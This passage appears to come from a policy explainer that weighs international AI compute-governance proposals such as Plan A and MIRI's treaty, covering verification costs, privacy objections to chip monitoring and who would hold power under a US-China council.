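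Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but warn that better AI and new development methods would weaken it. They also see no political will for it yet. Astral Codex Ten expects that even in Plan A's scenario, governments would not take the idea seriously until 2028 or 2029. If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 300-fold during a wait of two and a half years. Astral Codex Ten argues that once university equipment was enough to train a dangerous AI, rivals could no longer verify any deal, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

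### What monitoring costs

The equipment would be fairly cheap. Rodriguez and Cox, in a podcast summary of Plan A, report that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centres that owners could declare. They estimate that the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that verification would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre. Epoch AI estimates that one gigawatt of computing costs $38 billion, so verification would add $38 million to $380 million.

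A long halt would also postpone any benefits of more advanced AI. Astral Codex Ten argues that the risks AI might help reduce, such as pandemics and nuclear war, continue during the delay, so after a few decades waiting could become more dangerous than going ahead. This is a stronger objection to MIRI's treaty than to Plan A, which lets capabilities rise.

The sharpest dispute is over privacy and freedom. One critic of strict controls, an expert on AI workloads who played a leading role in advising the American government on chip exports, spent months looking for a way to detect dangerous uses of chips without exposing other uses, and concluded that there probably isn't one. The critic argues that the usual comparison with uranium is misleading, because a government can control uranium without watching how people use the electricity made from it, while AI chips are themselves a general-purpose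 technology. Controlling them closely therefore means looking into the work of the people and businesses that use them. The critic accepts some export controls and customer checks, but fears that stricter control could help an authoritarian government stay in power permanently.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies that Plan A's rules resemble those for medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies that handle these drugs must register, submit to inspections and guard their stock. The rules annoy doctors and patients, but the drugs remain cheap and most people hardly notice. Alexander estimates that the chip industry is now about as heavily regulated as the median American industry, and that Plan A would move it into the most regulated 5 percent and raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent. A chip expert he consulted agreed about where the industry would end up, but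 thought it was now at the 20th percentile. The American government has already required chipmakers to check their customers, with little public protest.

Alexander considers the ban on new open-weight models a real loss of freedom, but he thinks the loss may be small because companies may stop giving away models that cost billions of dollars to train anyway. A researcher who wants to study or modify a model privately would still lose something, because repeating the training from published algorithms would take a great deal of compute.

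Each side is more persuasive at a different scale. Five companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The remaining 5.8 million H100-equivalents could fill at most 58 sites of 100,000 chips, which would be regulated much like factories. The same chips could fill more than 360,000 clusters of 16. The actual number would be far lower, but many clusters would belong to universities, hospitals and small companies, where inspectors would see medical data and unfinished research. Classifiers that use only power draw and similar signals would be less intrusive, but they cannot tell a dangerous biological model from a useful one.

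So keeping smaller actors away from the frontier would require comparatively little money or loss of privacy. Stopping them from training small dangerous models would require the kind of inspection the critic fears, and even MIRI's limit of 16 chips would miss many of those models.

### Who would hold the power

Distributed monitoring divides up the work of observing, but someone still has to set the limits and be able to stop violations. In Scher and colleagues' draft, an Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. They want to keep it small so that it can respond quickly. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, but the two powers would raise the limits together. Astral Codex Ten describes other states as observers without a real vote.

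Krier argues that Plan A would give governments the means of repression, including devices that record a data centre's network traffic and the ability to shut down most training. He thinks the plan's checks are designed to catch countries that break the deal and would do little to stop a government from abusing its powers. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the designers answer that the American government can already inspect data centres, take control of a company under emergency laws or block its exports. They say their plan would spread power by letting the public and foreign governments see what only one government can see now.

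The reply is convincing about information, because a government would find it harder to train a secretly loyal AI if foreign auditors and the public could read the code. It is less convincing about force, because powers that a government now uses rarely, and has to justify in court, would become routine in every large data centre. Mutual control would restrain each superpower only while the two remained rivals. If they agreed to favour their own companies, no third party could switch off their chips.

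A government might also adopt only the parts of the plan that suit it. Alexander worries that it could ban open-weight models but never require companies to publish their algorithms. Smaller actors would then lose the models they can use today without gaining access to the frontier, and power would be more concentrated than before.

Control of the chip supply makes other promises easy to break. The leading powers could offer a smaller country compute in return for joining, then stop delivering new chips if it objected to a decision. Its existing chips would fall behind within a few years. It could keep using algorithms that were already public, but could do little with them at the frontier without more chips. A country would have a stronger position if the others depended on it, as they depend on the Netherlands for ASML's lithography machines, but very few countries have that kind of leverage.
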